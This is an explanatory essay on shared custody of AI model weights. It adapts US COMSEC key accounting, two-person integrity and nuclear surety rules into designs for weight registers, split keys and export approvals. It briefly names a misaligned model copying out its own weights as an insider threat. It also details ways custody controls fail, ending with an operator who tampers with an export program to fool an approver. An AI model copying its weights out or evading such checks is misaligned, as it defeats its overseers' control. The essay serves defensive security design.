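# COMSEC Custodianship and Two-Person Integrity as Models for Shared Custody of AI Weights

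## Who can copy a model's weights, and what split custody would prevent

Shared custody of AI weights is an arrangement in which several people or organisations must act together before anyone can copy a trained AI model. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies the files that store them has the model. Governments and companies have older practices for similar problems, which serve as models here. Communications security (COMSEC), the US government's system for protecting cryptographic keys and equipment, provides a way to account for every copy of a secret and, through two-person integrity, to keep anyone from being alone with the most sensitive ones. Nuclear custody can leave a weapon with one organisation and the means of using it with another. In escrow, an owner deposits material with a third party who must release it on agreed conditions, so a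 customer can rely on something it does not hold.

### What the weights are and why a copy matters

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly against a huge body of text until the model predicts that text well. Using the finished weights requires software that matches the model's design and enough computing power to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, with the less than half a cent it costs to produce about 750 words with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The need for matching software may not stop a thief either, since RAND thinks they might infer the design from the structure of the weights.

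The thief can also use the model without following the owner's rules. Many of the limits on what a model will do are trained into its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove those limits and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

Weights are better suited to custody than most of what an AI company knows, because the company can gather them on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

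The files are large. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Copying these weights requires no theft, because the model's maker, Moonshot AI, put them online in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. RAND counted size as a help to the defender, because moving terabytes is easier to notice than moving a document. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) concluded that size gives weaker protection than such figures suggest.

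Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer's service keeps running and a check of its storage shows nothing missing. Any traces would be in access logs and network records, which help only if someone reads them and the intruder has not tampered with them. The developer also cannot cancel the copy as it could a stolen password.

The lack of known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues evidently do not class these leaks as theft. Both leaks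 became public, but a thief who kept the weights private would give no such sign. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before discovery, and that many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public.

### One model in four states

This example involves a model the size of Kimi K3 and three organisations. The developer trains and owns the model. The cloud host owns the data centre and the machines. The government customer is an agency that wants to use the model, either over a connection to the host's data centre or on its own machines.

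During training, the developer periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, gives the storage needed under a common training method. The working weights take 2 bytes per parameter, and a more precise master copy and the running averages used to compute each update take another 12 bytes in total. At 2.8 trillion parameters, a full checkpoint is about 39 terabytes, seven times the size of the finished file, but a thief who wanted only to run the model would not need most of it.

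*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that many people end up with access to a model's weights because data collection and training take an immense effort from many teams. If the developer rents its machines, the host's administrators may have access too. Training also spreads the model across many accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and with some methods no single chip holds the whole model. This gives no protection against an administrator who controls all the chips or can read the storage where the pieces of a checkpoint end up, although it can resemble split custody.

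After training, the finished weights are stored, normally encrypted, so a copier needs both the file and the key that decrypts it. A host that stores the encrypted file but does not run the key service can duplicate the file without learning anything about the weights. Back-ups and forgotten duplicates weaken this protection. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the routes to theft and notes that one such copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence.

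Weights travel from the developer to the host, between data centres, or out to the customer. If they are encrypted, a network operator or courier cannot read them, and the exposure shifts to the two ends, where someone has the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI systems, confines each store of weights to one building and caps the rate at which data can leave it. It requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. After delivery, a second organisation has a copy in its own building and is in charge of it.

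Accelerators need the weights in readable form to answer a request. On ordinary equipment, whoever administers the machine can then read the weights out of memory, even if they are encrypted on disk. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by using processors that shield data in use from the machine's operator. Shah and colleagues regard it as a major route to protecting weights in use, and say that purely mathematical methods of computing on encrypted data remain too inefficient for models of this size.

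This last state is also the most widespread. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, notes that a model in service runs on rented accelerators in shared data centres, at many sites at once, and that its weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. An intruder therefore has many places to try and plenty of time. If the agency runs the model on its own premises, its administrators have the access that the host's administrators had, and the developer may not see anything they do.

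### No single employee, or no single organisation

Split custody means no party can copy the weights alone. A party can be a person or an organisation, and people often fail to distinguish the two.

For individuals, the test is whether one employee, using every permission, key and door pass they hold, could leave with usable weights. Shah and colleagues propose a similar goal, limiting how many people can "unilaterally access model weights". RAND's list of threats includes bribery, extortion and job candidates planted by an adversary, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company aggressively cuts the number of authorised people, for instance to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the dispute with narrow software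 interfaces that let many people work with a model while very few can read its files.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might try to copy its own weights out, as a distinct form of insider threat. A rule requiring two approvals also provides little protection if one employee gives the first and an AI agent under that employee's control gives the second.

A harsher test is whether everyone in one organisation, acting together on management's orders and using all the machines and keys the organisation controls, could copy the weights. A developer whose rules require two approvals may pass the first test and still fail this one, because its chief executive can tell two people to approve, or change the rules. Outside pressure can have the same effect. RAND warns that companies will find their weights significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence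 services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

Both sides of a government contract have reasons to want the stronger guarantee. The developer may fear that the agency will remove the model's limits. The agency may have tuned the model on secret material and want assurance that the developer cannot take a copy of that version. The guarantee is hard to give, partly because the developer starts out with the original model.

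A scheme that meets the organisation-level goal mostly meets the person-level goal too. If the developer as a whole cannot copy the weights, no developer employee can, unless that employee also has access at the host, as a contractor might. But one dishonest person in each of two organisations may be enough to defeat the scheme, so a careful design would also keep two-person rules inside each organisation.

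### Copying, running, altering and destroying

A party that holds a model's weights can copy them, run the model, alter it or destroy it. An arrangement that divides one of these powers may leave the others with one person. For example, a company could require two approvals before anyone starts the model but still let one storage administrator copy the file alone.

Customers routinely run models without access to the weight files, by sending requests and receiving answers through an application programming interface (API). RAND observes that most uses of weights, even inside the developer, do not require free read access to them. Customers can also have a model altered without receiving a copy, if the developer tunes it on their data and keeps the result on its own servers.

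The table shows who has which power in an ordinary deployment without split custody or confidential computing, assuming that the host can read the memory of its own machines.

| Power | Developer | Cloud host | Government customer using an API | Government customer on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run | Yes | Yes, with its copy | Yes, within the developer's limits | Yes |
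| Alter | Yes | Yes, with its copy | Only through a tuning service | Yes |
| Destroy | The copies it controls | The copies on its machines | No | The copies on its machines |

The "No" under copying for API users means only that they cannot copy the weight files. Shah and colleagues cite work in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design through repeated requests, and a rival can also train a new model to imitate the original's answers. Custody of the files does not prevent either method.

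Dividing the power to copy the weights tends to give each holder the power to destroy them. Suppose the only copy of the weights is encrypted, and two organisations each hold a part of the key, both of which are needed for decryption. Neither can copy the weights alone, but either can stop the model by withholding its part, and if one part is permanently lost, so are the weights. RAND accepts a risk of this kind at its highest security level, where it rules out any back-up route to the keys. An agency that relies on the model for urgent work might well choose to keep a spare key, even though that key would also have to be guarded.

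### RAND's security levels

RAND grades a system by the strongest attacker it can probably stop, and it pairs five security levels (SL1 to SL5) with five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity"). SL1 should stop an amateur with limited training, several days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 should stop a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider who has far less money and skill but already has access. SL4 should stop standard operations by leading state services, each comparable to a hundred specialists with a year and $10 million. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most, comparable to a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion and methods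 years ahead of public knowledge. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft includes two-person rules for the most sensitive work, want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

RAND's scheme first includes approval by more than one person at SL3, the level where insiders first appear among the attackers. None of its levels covers the organisation-level goal of stopping an organisation from copying the weights on its own. RAND wrote the measures for AI companies to apply to themselves, so the developer is always the defender. A developer that reached SL5 could still copy its own weights whenever its management chose, and so could an agency that ran the model in its own SL5 building.

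## How the COMSEC system accounts for every copy of a key

Nobody can check a promise to split custody of AI weights without knowing how many copies exist and who holds each one. Governments have the same problem with cryptographic keys. A key is a short secret that lets a radio or computer encrypt and decrypt messages. Every station on a network may need the same key, so copies end up on ships, in vehicles and in offices, and one lost copy can expose everything the key protects.

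The US government tracks copies of keys through the COMSEC material control system. The Department of the Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) is a guide to the system for commanders and users. The US Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) is a longer and stricter rulebook that also covers the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard. Neither is evidence of how faithfully people follow the rules, but the rules are precise enough to adapt to AI weights.

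### Who answers for a key

A military unit keeps its keys in a COMSEC account. The commanding officer appoints an account manager, whom older texts call the custodian, to run it. The commanding officer may let subordinates sign the paperwork but remains responsible for the account. The manager receives, stores, counts and hands out the keys, and makes sure they are destroyed on time. Alternates have the same training and take over when the manager is away. The Army wants three alternates if the account holds top secret material. The *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* asserts that security failures are rarer where a command's leaders are involved in the process.

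Users sign for the keys they need and must guard them and report anything that might endanger them.

Outside the account, a controlling authority directs the network that uses a key, sets the dates on which each key takes effect and expires, authorises replacements and evaluates incidents. A central office of record, also outside the account, keeps the master record of what each account holds, so a manager who lost a key could not hide the loss by editing the unit's own list. Within the account, the Army also bars whoever archives the audit logs of the account's computer from holding any other role in the key management system.

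Outsiders also inspect the accounts. Army auditors visit each one every 24 months, usually with about 45 days' notice, but may come unannounced if they have concerns. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a checklist for military sites, assigns inspections to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the sponsoring service.

Private companies can hold COMSEC accounts, which makes the system a closer precedent for AI developers. Under Army rules, a contractor may run an account if its government contract authorises one, and it appoints its own manager and alternates at grades comparable to the government's. NSA's central facilities register contractor accounts and keep the master record for non-military accounts that no other record office serves. The U.S. Navy is stricter with its own accounts, whose managers and alternates must be service members or government civil servants. Contractors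 may serve only in supporting roles, such as clerk or witness, under the manager's supervision.

### One key from production to destruction

The Navy manual illustrates its labelling system with a key called USKAT D 2333, edition BC, number 18. USKAT D 2333 is the short title, which names the item. The edition distinguishes one issue from the next, and the number identifies a single copy. Suppose this key is a monthly key on paper tape for a radio network.

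NSA produces the tape and ships it, normally by military courier, with a transfer report that lists the package's contents. The sender also files the report electronically with the receiving account and the central office of record, so the central office knows a key is on its way before anyone confirms its arrival.

Two people at the receiving account open the package, one of them the manager or an alternate. They inspect the inner wrapping for tampering and compare the contents with the report. The account then has three business days to send a receipt to the sender and the central office, which relieves the sender of accountability for the tape. If no receipt comes, the sender issues reminders 30, 40 and 50 days after shipment. If the account still hasn't responded 60 days after the first reminder, the lack of response becomes a reportable incident.

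The tape now appears on the account's inventory. Twice a year the central office asks each Navy account for its list, compares it with its own database and sends back the differences. An item is "short" if the central office has a record of it but the account does not list it, and "excess" if the account lists it but the central office has no record of it. The account has 90 days from the original request to explain every difference. Separately, the manager or an alternate goes through the physical holdings with a witness, and they check the title, edition and number of each item by eye. When a new manager takes over, the outgoing manager counts the holdings while the successor watches, and the outgoing manager remains responsible until the central office has reconciled the result.

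A radio operator who needs the tape signs a hand receipt, a form that makes the operator responsible for guarding it. The Department of the Army requires the manager to check the operator's clearance, storage and need for the key before issuing the tape. The manager still answers to the central office for the tape, whereas transferring it to another account would also transfer that duty. Hand receipts last up to two years, after which the user must sign again. The Navy generally lets users have a key no more than 30 days before it takes effect.

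On the first day of the next month, a new edition supersedes the tape, and nobody may use the old one again. The old tape is still worth stealing, because an enemy who recorded last month's messages could read them with it. Army rules therefore require that it be destroyed within 12 hours of supersession, with a destruction official and a witness present throughout.

Under Navy rules, one person reads the material's title, edition, number and segment aloud while the other checks them against the destruction form, and then they swap roles. Both sign only after they have seen the material destroyed, and putting it in a burn bag does not count as destruction. For material that the central office tracks, the account reports destruction at least monthly. Mistakes still happen, and the Navy says failure to follow destruction procedures is among the main causes of COMSEC incidents.

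### Accountability codes and electronic keys

Every accountable item has a code that sets its minimum record-keeping. The inventory intervals in the table are the Army's, but the Navy counts all five kinds twice a year.

| Code | Material | How the system tracks it | Army inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | By serial number, reported to the central office | Every six months |
| 2 | Physical | By quantity, reported to the central office | Every six months |
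| 4 | Physical | By the local account, after receipt | Yearly and when the manager changes |
| 6 | Electronic key | Reported to the central office from production to destruction | Every six months |
| 7 | Electronic key | By the account that generated it | Yearly and when the manager changes |

An item's accounting code is separate from its classification. The code determines how people account for the item, and the classification determines how they store and handle it, so top secret and unclassified items can both have code 1.

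Numbering works well for paper keys. If the Navy authorises copies of a code 1 key with the number 123456, the first copy becomes 3456001 and the second 3456002, and each has its own line in the records. Electronic keys are harder to number because two copies of a file are identical. Navy software can give an electronic key the number 0, and only keys designated "copy none, move once" have a real accounting number. Taken literally, the designation means that the holder may not duplicate the key and may move it only once, a rule that depends on the software enforcing it. The rule would explain why these keys have real numbers, since there is only ever one copy of each to identify.

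Navy inventories of electronic keys are also weaker than those of paper keys. The manager checks the entries on the accounting system's screen, normally without a witness. This check can reveal that the records disagree, but not that someone has copied a key out of the system.

The Army avoids some of this trouble by concentrating on keys in readable form. It often distributes a key encrypted with a second key, and it does not treat the encrypted key as cryptographic material until someone decrypts it. Users still sign for the encrypted package when it arrives. Once decrypted, the key needs full safeguarding and accounting, except that a key decrypted inside a machine that cannot output it in readable form needs no additional accounting. Users can also destroy an encrypted key by erasing every copy of the second key, without having to find every copy of the encrypted file.

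### Incidents and the presumption of compromise

The Army sorts reportable incidents into three categories. A physical incident is a loss of control over the material, such as theft, tampering or unauthorised viewing. A cryptographic incident is an equipment fault or human error that weakens the encryption. A personnel incident concerns someone who knows about or has access to the material, for example when a foreign service tries to recruit them. A lesser class, the administrative incident, covers breaches of procedure that did not endanger the material but could lead to something worse if repeated.

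Under the Navy's guidance on judging these cases, evaluators should treat a lost key as compromised even if someone believes they destroyed it but has no record of doing so. The same applies to a key that turns up again, unless the account can show continuous secure handling. If a person with access goes missing, the Navy does not assume a compromise, but someone must inventory everything that person could have reached. After an incident, a manager needs approval from outside the account to remove a missing key from the books.

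When there is substantial evidence of a compromise, the controlling authority normally puts a replacement key into effect at once. Units that cannot receive the new key lose contact with the network, so the Army lets commanders keep using a compromised key when no replacement is available or when changing keys might harm operations.

### A register of weight copies

These rules fit the earlier example of a developer, a cloud host and a government customer with a 5.6-terabyte model. Each organisation would appoint a custodian and alternates for the copies in its own buildings, and a record office outside all three would keep the master register. The Army's central offices of record also generate and distribute keys, but an office for weights would need only the register, not the weights or the means of decrypting them. It would have to guard the register, because a thief could use it to find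 the copies. For a similar reason, the Navy classifies some COMSEC accounting reports, including those that give the effective dates of classified keys.

When a Navy account generates its own key, three people sign a generation report, and if the key is centrally tracked, the account needs the central office's approval beforehand. An AI developer could file an equivalent report when training ends, as the first entry for the model's weights, giving the model's name and version and the location and custodian of each copy.

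Training produces many checkpoints, and reporting every one to an outside office would make the useful entries hard to find. The developer could track short-lived checkpoints locally, as an account does with code 7 keys, and report any that it keeps. A checkpoint from late in training may be almost as valuable as the finished model, so the rule would need a firm limit on how long a checkpoint can stay off the central register.

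The numbering problem arises again because copies of the weights are identical files. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a file contains the registered weights, but it can't distinguish between copies because they all have the same hash. One remedy is to encrypt each stored copy with a different key. The encrypted files then differ, and the register can link each one to a location, a custodian and a decryption key.

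The Army's two rules on encrypted keys would keep the register to a manageable size. An encrypted copy of the weights could have light controls, with strict ones only for its decryption key and for any place where the weights become readable. If the host runs the model on ordinary servers, where an administrator can read the memory, each running copy needs an entry. Loading the model creates no new accountable copy if the chips can decrypt the weights but cannot release them. Without that exception, every restart of every server would add a line to the register. The exception depends on whether real hardware meets this condition, which is a separate question.

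| Copy | Holder | Condition | Treatment in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, copy 1 | Developer | Encrypted in storage | Listed, with strict control of its decryption key |
| Final model, copy 2 | Cloud host | Encrypted in storage | Listed, with strict control of its decryption key |
| Copy 2 in use | Cloud host | Readable in ordinary server memory | Separate entry for each running copy |
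| Final model, copy 3 | Government customer | Encrypted in storage | Listed, with strict control of its decryption key |
| Copy 3 in use | Government customer | Readable only inside hardware that cannot release it | No further entry |
| Tuned version, copy 1 | Government customer | Encrypted in storage | Listed as a new version |

Encrypted copies of weights should still be tracked, even if less strictly than unencrypted ones. A radio key may be obsolete within a month, so a thief who takes it in encrypted form has little time to get the key that decrypts it. But someone who stole encrypted weights could wait years for the decryption key to leak and still end up with a working model.

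Deliveries between the three organisations would be transfers, with a report to the record office and a receipt in return. The Army does not allow hand receipts between accounts, and its reason applies here too. The developer could hardly answer for a copy in an agency building that it may not enter. The agency's own custodian could then issue the copy by hand receipt to the team that runs the servers. The COMSEC deadlines for receipts suit couriers and ships at sea but are far too long for weights. Computers at both ends could confirm a delivery in minutes, so a day without confirmation would be reason enough to investigate.

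Inventories could also be done more often. The custodian's software could check the storage systems against the register every day and search for unregistered weight files. This would catch the forgotten back-ups and extra copies that RAND listed among the routes to theft. The search might miss files that an intruder had compressed or re-encrypted, so a clean result would mainly show that nobody had carelessly left copies behind.

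Weights have no natural supersession date, since an old model still works after a new one comes out, so the register would have to include an end date for each issued copy. That date could be tied to the contract or the arrival of the next version, and after it the holder would have to sign for the copy again or destroy it. Two people would witness and record the destruction. They could meet a 12-hour deadline by erasing every copy of the decryption key instead of overwriting terabytes of storage, but any unencrypted copies would still be usable and would have to be dealt with separately.

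### Stolen weights have no replacement

A new key makes the stolen one useless for any message sent after the change. Earlier messages remain exposed if an enemy recorded them, and in the Army, the controlling authority orders a review of that traffic where warranted. All of the damage from stolen weights is lasting in the same way. The developer can train a better model, but the thief's copy will work as well as before and lose value only as other models overtake it.

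After a leak, the register could still help narrow down which copy leaked and who had charge of it, and show which other copies were exposed to the same weakness. The custodians could re-encrypt those copies under new keys and withdraw access from anyone who no longer needed it.

The lack of a replacement for weights also weakens two COMSEC practices that depend on replacing keys. One is the six-month inventory. A monthly key that disappears just after an inventory expires long before the next one, which limits the damage even though inventories are infrequent. Weights that disappear just after an inventory are still valuable six months later.

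The other is the presumption that a lost key is compromised. When an account reports a loss too readily, the network has to replace some keys and accept some inconvenience. A developer that declares its weights compromised has no comparable remedy and may face angry customers and government investigators, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that a missing drive was probably wiped. Someone outside the organisation that lost the copy should therefore decide whether to treat it as compromised, as happens when a controlling authority evaluates an incident at a unit it does not command.

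### Copies that never enter the register

Inventories can detect missing items, but copying AI weights leaves the original in place, so every later inventory will balance. Keys can be copied too, and the Navy lists unauthorised photography and reproduction of a key among its physical incidents. Keys on paper tape also have protective packaging, which should show damage if someone opens it to read the key. A file on a server has no such packaging, and access logs are only a partial substitute.

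A register therefore protects better against negligence than against betrayal. It helps indirectly against betrayal, because fewer authorised copies leave fewer places to steal from, and an employee found with an unregistered copy cannot claim that it is routine. Preventing copying requires other controls, such as two-person handling or hardware that prevents the weights from being exported.

The gap is wider when the suspect is a whole organisation. NSA can account for many keys from the moment of production because it makes them. An AI developer makes its own weights, so the outside record office learns of a model only when the developer reports it. Managers could set aside a private copy before filing the first report, and every later count would still match the register.

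## Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons

An inventory cannot show whether a key has been copied, so the COMSEC system forbids anyone to be alone with its most sensitive keys. This rule is called two-person integrity (TPI). The US military has a similar rule for nuclear weapons, where the main worry is tampering rather than copying.

### What the definition requires

The U.S. Navy defines TPI as a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from gaining access alone. It requires at least two authorised people, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task they are doing. The Department of the Army uses nearly identical wording, taken from a national glossary.

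Under two-person integrity, whenever someone handles a cryptographic key, two people must be able to see each other and the key the whole time. Both must also have the right security clearance and permission to handle the key.

The ability to detect a wrong step depends on the task. Someone who can tell whether a paper tape has burned completely may not know whether a colleague is sending an electronic key to the right place. The Army comes close to relaxing this requirement when an account has fewer than three fully trained managers. Commanders may then give alternates a "TPI-only" role before they finish their COMSEC training, provided they have the clearance. These alternates serve only as the second person in top secret transactions and may not have log-in accounts on the key management system. They therefore can't make an electronic transfer themselves, but they may miss an error that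 a trained manager would notice.

### Handling a top secret key

The Navy keeps top secret cryptographic keys in a vault or safe whose lock needs two combinations, A and B. No manager may know both combinations to the same safe, and no one person may change both or test both after a change. If one person learns both outside an emergency, the account's staff must change the combinations, count the contents and report a physical incident, even if nothing is missing.

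Once the safe is open, the presence rule applies. Any cleared person with permission to handle the key, such as the account's clerk, can then be the second person. Under Army rules, two people sign the receipt when a user takes a top secret key. Two people also stay with the key throughout its destruction, as with other accountable COMSEC material.

A no-lone zone applies the same idea to a space. Whenever anyone is inside, at least two cleared people must be there and remain in sight of each other. The Navy requires no-lone zones wherever a facility generates keys. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) says a no-lone zone requires two people in the area where the key is, while TPI requires both to directly handle and safeguard it. A no-lone zone can therefore protect a machine that is running with a key installed, but loading or changing the key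 always requires TPI.

Watching a machine around the clock takes many people, so the Navy accepts substitutes. A unit can put the equipment in a cage with two locks, fix bars with two locks across the rack, or install a camera and have someone watch the screen constantly.

Both services treat a lapse in TPI as a reportable incident. If someone spends five minutes alone with a top secret key, the account has to report it even without evidence of copying. An AI developer would need the same standard for weights, since someone could copy them without leaving evidence.

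The arrangements for emergencies are looser. The Navy has units record each combination, wrap it in foil and seal it in its own envelope, but the envelopes may share a safe that has only one lock. One person who can open that safe could open both envelopes and learn both combinations. The next monthly inspection should reveal the broken seals, but it could be weeks away.

In an emergency, the commanding officer can also order any COMSEC safe opened if two people are present. TPI therefore restrains individuals but would not meet the organisation-level goal for weights.

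### Which keys need two people

The Navy requires two-person integrity (TPI) for top secret keys marked CRYPTO. Local commands and their superiors decide whether to require it for keys classified secret or below. The rule also covers removable media that hold an unencrypted top secret key and machines from which someone could extract such a key. It does not apply to a machine that cannot output its key, or one whose key port is behind a two-person lock.

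A fill device is a portable unit that loads keys into equipment. Users must apply TPI even to an empty one if it is near a machine from which someone could use it to extract a top secret key. A blank drive beside a server with readable weights presents the same risk, because someone could copy the weights onto it.

Most of the exceptions are for people who cannot easily work in pairs. Navy and Marine field units are exempt during operations and tactical exercises, as are the communications staff of admirals deployed away from their headquarters. A single aircrew member may carry a loaded fill device to the flight line if it is in a box with two-person locks. Repair shops that handle no operational keys are also exempt. The Army lets commanders modify the rules in combat zones and other tactical situations.

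The U.S. Air Force's 1997 rules also exempted keys still sealed in NSA's protective packaging. One person could carry such a package across a base, and a colleague would inspect it for tampering on arrival and record the check. A unit needed a waiver from an Air Force headquarters office to let someone work alone with unsealed keys.

These exceptions are easier to accept for keys, which expire, than for weights.

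### The nuclear two-person rule

The U.S. Air Force calls its nuclear version the two-person concept. Its *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures, as under TPI, and must also understand the applicable safety and security requirements.

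The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out who qualifies. "Surety" covers the safety, security and control of the weapons. A commander authorises each team member, and a supervisor verifies that the person:

- holds a current reliability certification
- has completed nuclear surety training
- has been assigned to the task
- knows the surety requirements of that task
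- can promptly detect a wrong act

If one team member starts an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, the other must immediately try to stop it and then report it. The team keeps watch until it has secured the weapon or authorised people relieve it.

The certification normally comes from the Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the programme assesses mental stability and alertness, technical competence and reliability. It divides jobs into controlled positions, which require a secret clearance, and critical positions, which require a top secret clearance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires continuous evaluation of people in nuclear operations.

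Screening and pairing reinforce each other. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a thief. If managers pair people at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two such employees. These numbers are illustrative, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds if a dishonest employee can choose or recruit a partner.

The Air Force therefore does not let two people with only interim certification form a team, or let a guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone count as the partner of someone inside. The Department of Defense also bars people from teams that could reach a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how nuclear weapons might be vulnerable to unauthorised use. An AI developer could similarly bar engineers who know the weaknesses in its controls on exporting weights from serving on the two-person team for an export.

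A technician who doesn't qualify can still enter a no-lone zone for a specific task, but only with a two-person team as escort. The escorts must be able to tell when the technician does something wrong, so they need some understanding of the repair. Data centres would need escorts with similar knowledge whenever an outside engineer came to replace a part in a server with readable weights.

The U.S. Air Force counts it as a violation when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even without proof that the person touched anything. A brief separation without such an opportunity is not a violation, such as when someone uses a lavatory that is inside the zone but gives no access to the weapon.

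The Air Force also claims less for the rule than it did in 2013. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, a page on a nuclear history site, quotes a version from that year meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The Air Force now says the aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, because a watching colleague can usually intervene but does not make the act impossible.

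### Sealed authenticators

Ordinary two-person integrity rules do not cover sealed authenticators, which are packaged codes that help military units check whether a nuclear order is genuine. The Navy refers holders to a separate instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 1997 U.S. Air Force rules exclude sealed authenticators and material for the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

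Authenticators come under two-person control instead. It requires continuous surveillance and control by at least two authorised people who can detect incorrect procedures and know the safety and security requirements. TPI mainly limits access to a key. Two-person control must also protect the authenticator's integrity, because a stolen code could help a false order pass the check and a substituted one could make a genuine order fail it.

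Staffing and administration also differ. Handling an ordinary top secret key requires a clearance and enrolment in a cryptographic access programme. Sealed authenticators are classed as positive control material, and ClearanceJobs lists work with that material among the duties that require reliability certification. A Navy unit must get disposal instructions for authenticators from the controlling authority, because the central office of record cannot issue them.

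### Witnessing, approving and holding a part

"Two-person rule" can describe three different jobs for the second person. A witness watches the act and can object, intervene or report it, but the act is physically possible without them. An approver gives permission, which another person or a computer checks for before going ahead. A holder has something the act cannot happen without, such as a combination or part of a key.

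Launching the Titan II, an American nuclear missile, required two people. According to an account quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the crew had to turn two launch keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

| Rule | Job of the second person | How one person might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| TPI while handling a key | Witness | Copy the key without the witness noticing |
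| No-lone zone | Witness | Act where the other person cannot see clearly |
| Two signatures on receipt | Witness | Get a signature from someone who has not checked |
| Two people at destruction | Witness | Keep the key and destroy something that looks like it |
| Central office's approval before an account generates a tracked key | Approver | Generate the key without asking, if the equipment allows it |
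| Two combinations on a safe | Holder | Learn both combinations |
| Nuclear two-person concept | Witness who must intervene | Act before the other person can react |
| Two-person control of authenticators | Witness | Substitute a code without the witness noticing |
| Titan II launch keys | Holder | Find a way to turn both keys at once |

Some rules combine these jobs. During maintenance at a missile launch control point, the U.S. Air Force allows one qualified person to monitor a particular door alone, provided all critical components have left the site and the door has two combination locks. In one version of the procedure, that person has one combination and the maintenance team has the other, so both are holders. The team also puts a numbered wire seal on the door and checks the number with an off-site office when it attaches the seal and when it deliberately breaks it. The office acts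 as a remote witness. The team gets its seals daily and may not store spares on site, which makes it harder for someone to break a seal and replace it unnoticed.

### Copying a checkpoint to removable media

Suppose the developer in the earlier example needs to move a full training checkpoint, about 39 terabytes, to another data centre on a removable storage unit. An engineer, here called the operator, connects the unit and starts an export program. The program decrypts the stored checkpoint, re-encrypts it with a key belonging to the destination, and writes it to the unit. At one gigabyte per second, this takes nearly 11 hours.

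A witness sits beside the operator and checks the unit's serial number, the choice of checkpoint and the destination's key. Both stay until the unit is sealed or an authorised pair relieves them. The witness would probably notice a second drive, but a hidden program sending the weights over the network would be much harder to notice because the screen shows little of what the computer is doing. The operator could also return alone at night and make another copy, unless the room is a no-lone zone with two locks and the server refuses export commands from anywhere else.

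If exports need an approver, the storage system holds the operator's request until a colleague accepts it. The colleague can be in another city and needs only a few minutes. This prevents the operator from starting an export alone through the normal route. But an administrator who controls the storage system might switch off the check or read the files directly, and the approval doesn't protect the unit once the copy is finished.

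If an operator and a colleague each hold part of the key that decrypts a stored checkpoint, the operator and the storage administrator can copy only unreadable data until the parts are combined. On an ordinary computer, combining them could let the operator save the complete key and not need the colleague next time. The Navy's exemption for machines that cannot output their keys suggests combining the parts inside hardware that uses the key without releasing it. The decrypted weights would also need protection from the operator.

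A holder who supplies a part without looking at the request controls whether an export happens, but not what leaves or where it goes. COMSEC accounts address this by requiring the same two people to open the safe and stay while anyone handles the key. A developer could likewise have both holders supply their parts in person and then watch the export.

### An approver who cannot read the command

Suppose the approval screen shows only a job number and the name of the export program, and the operator has changed one line of the program so that it encrypts the checkpoint with the operator's own key instead of the destination's. The job number, the program's name and the size of the transfer all look normal. An honest colleague approves the request, and the operator, without an accomplice, leaves with a checkpoint they can decrypt at home.

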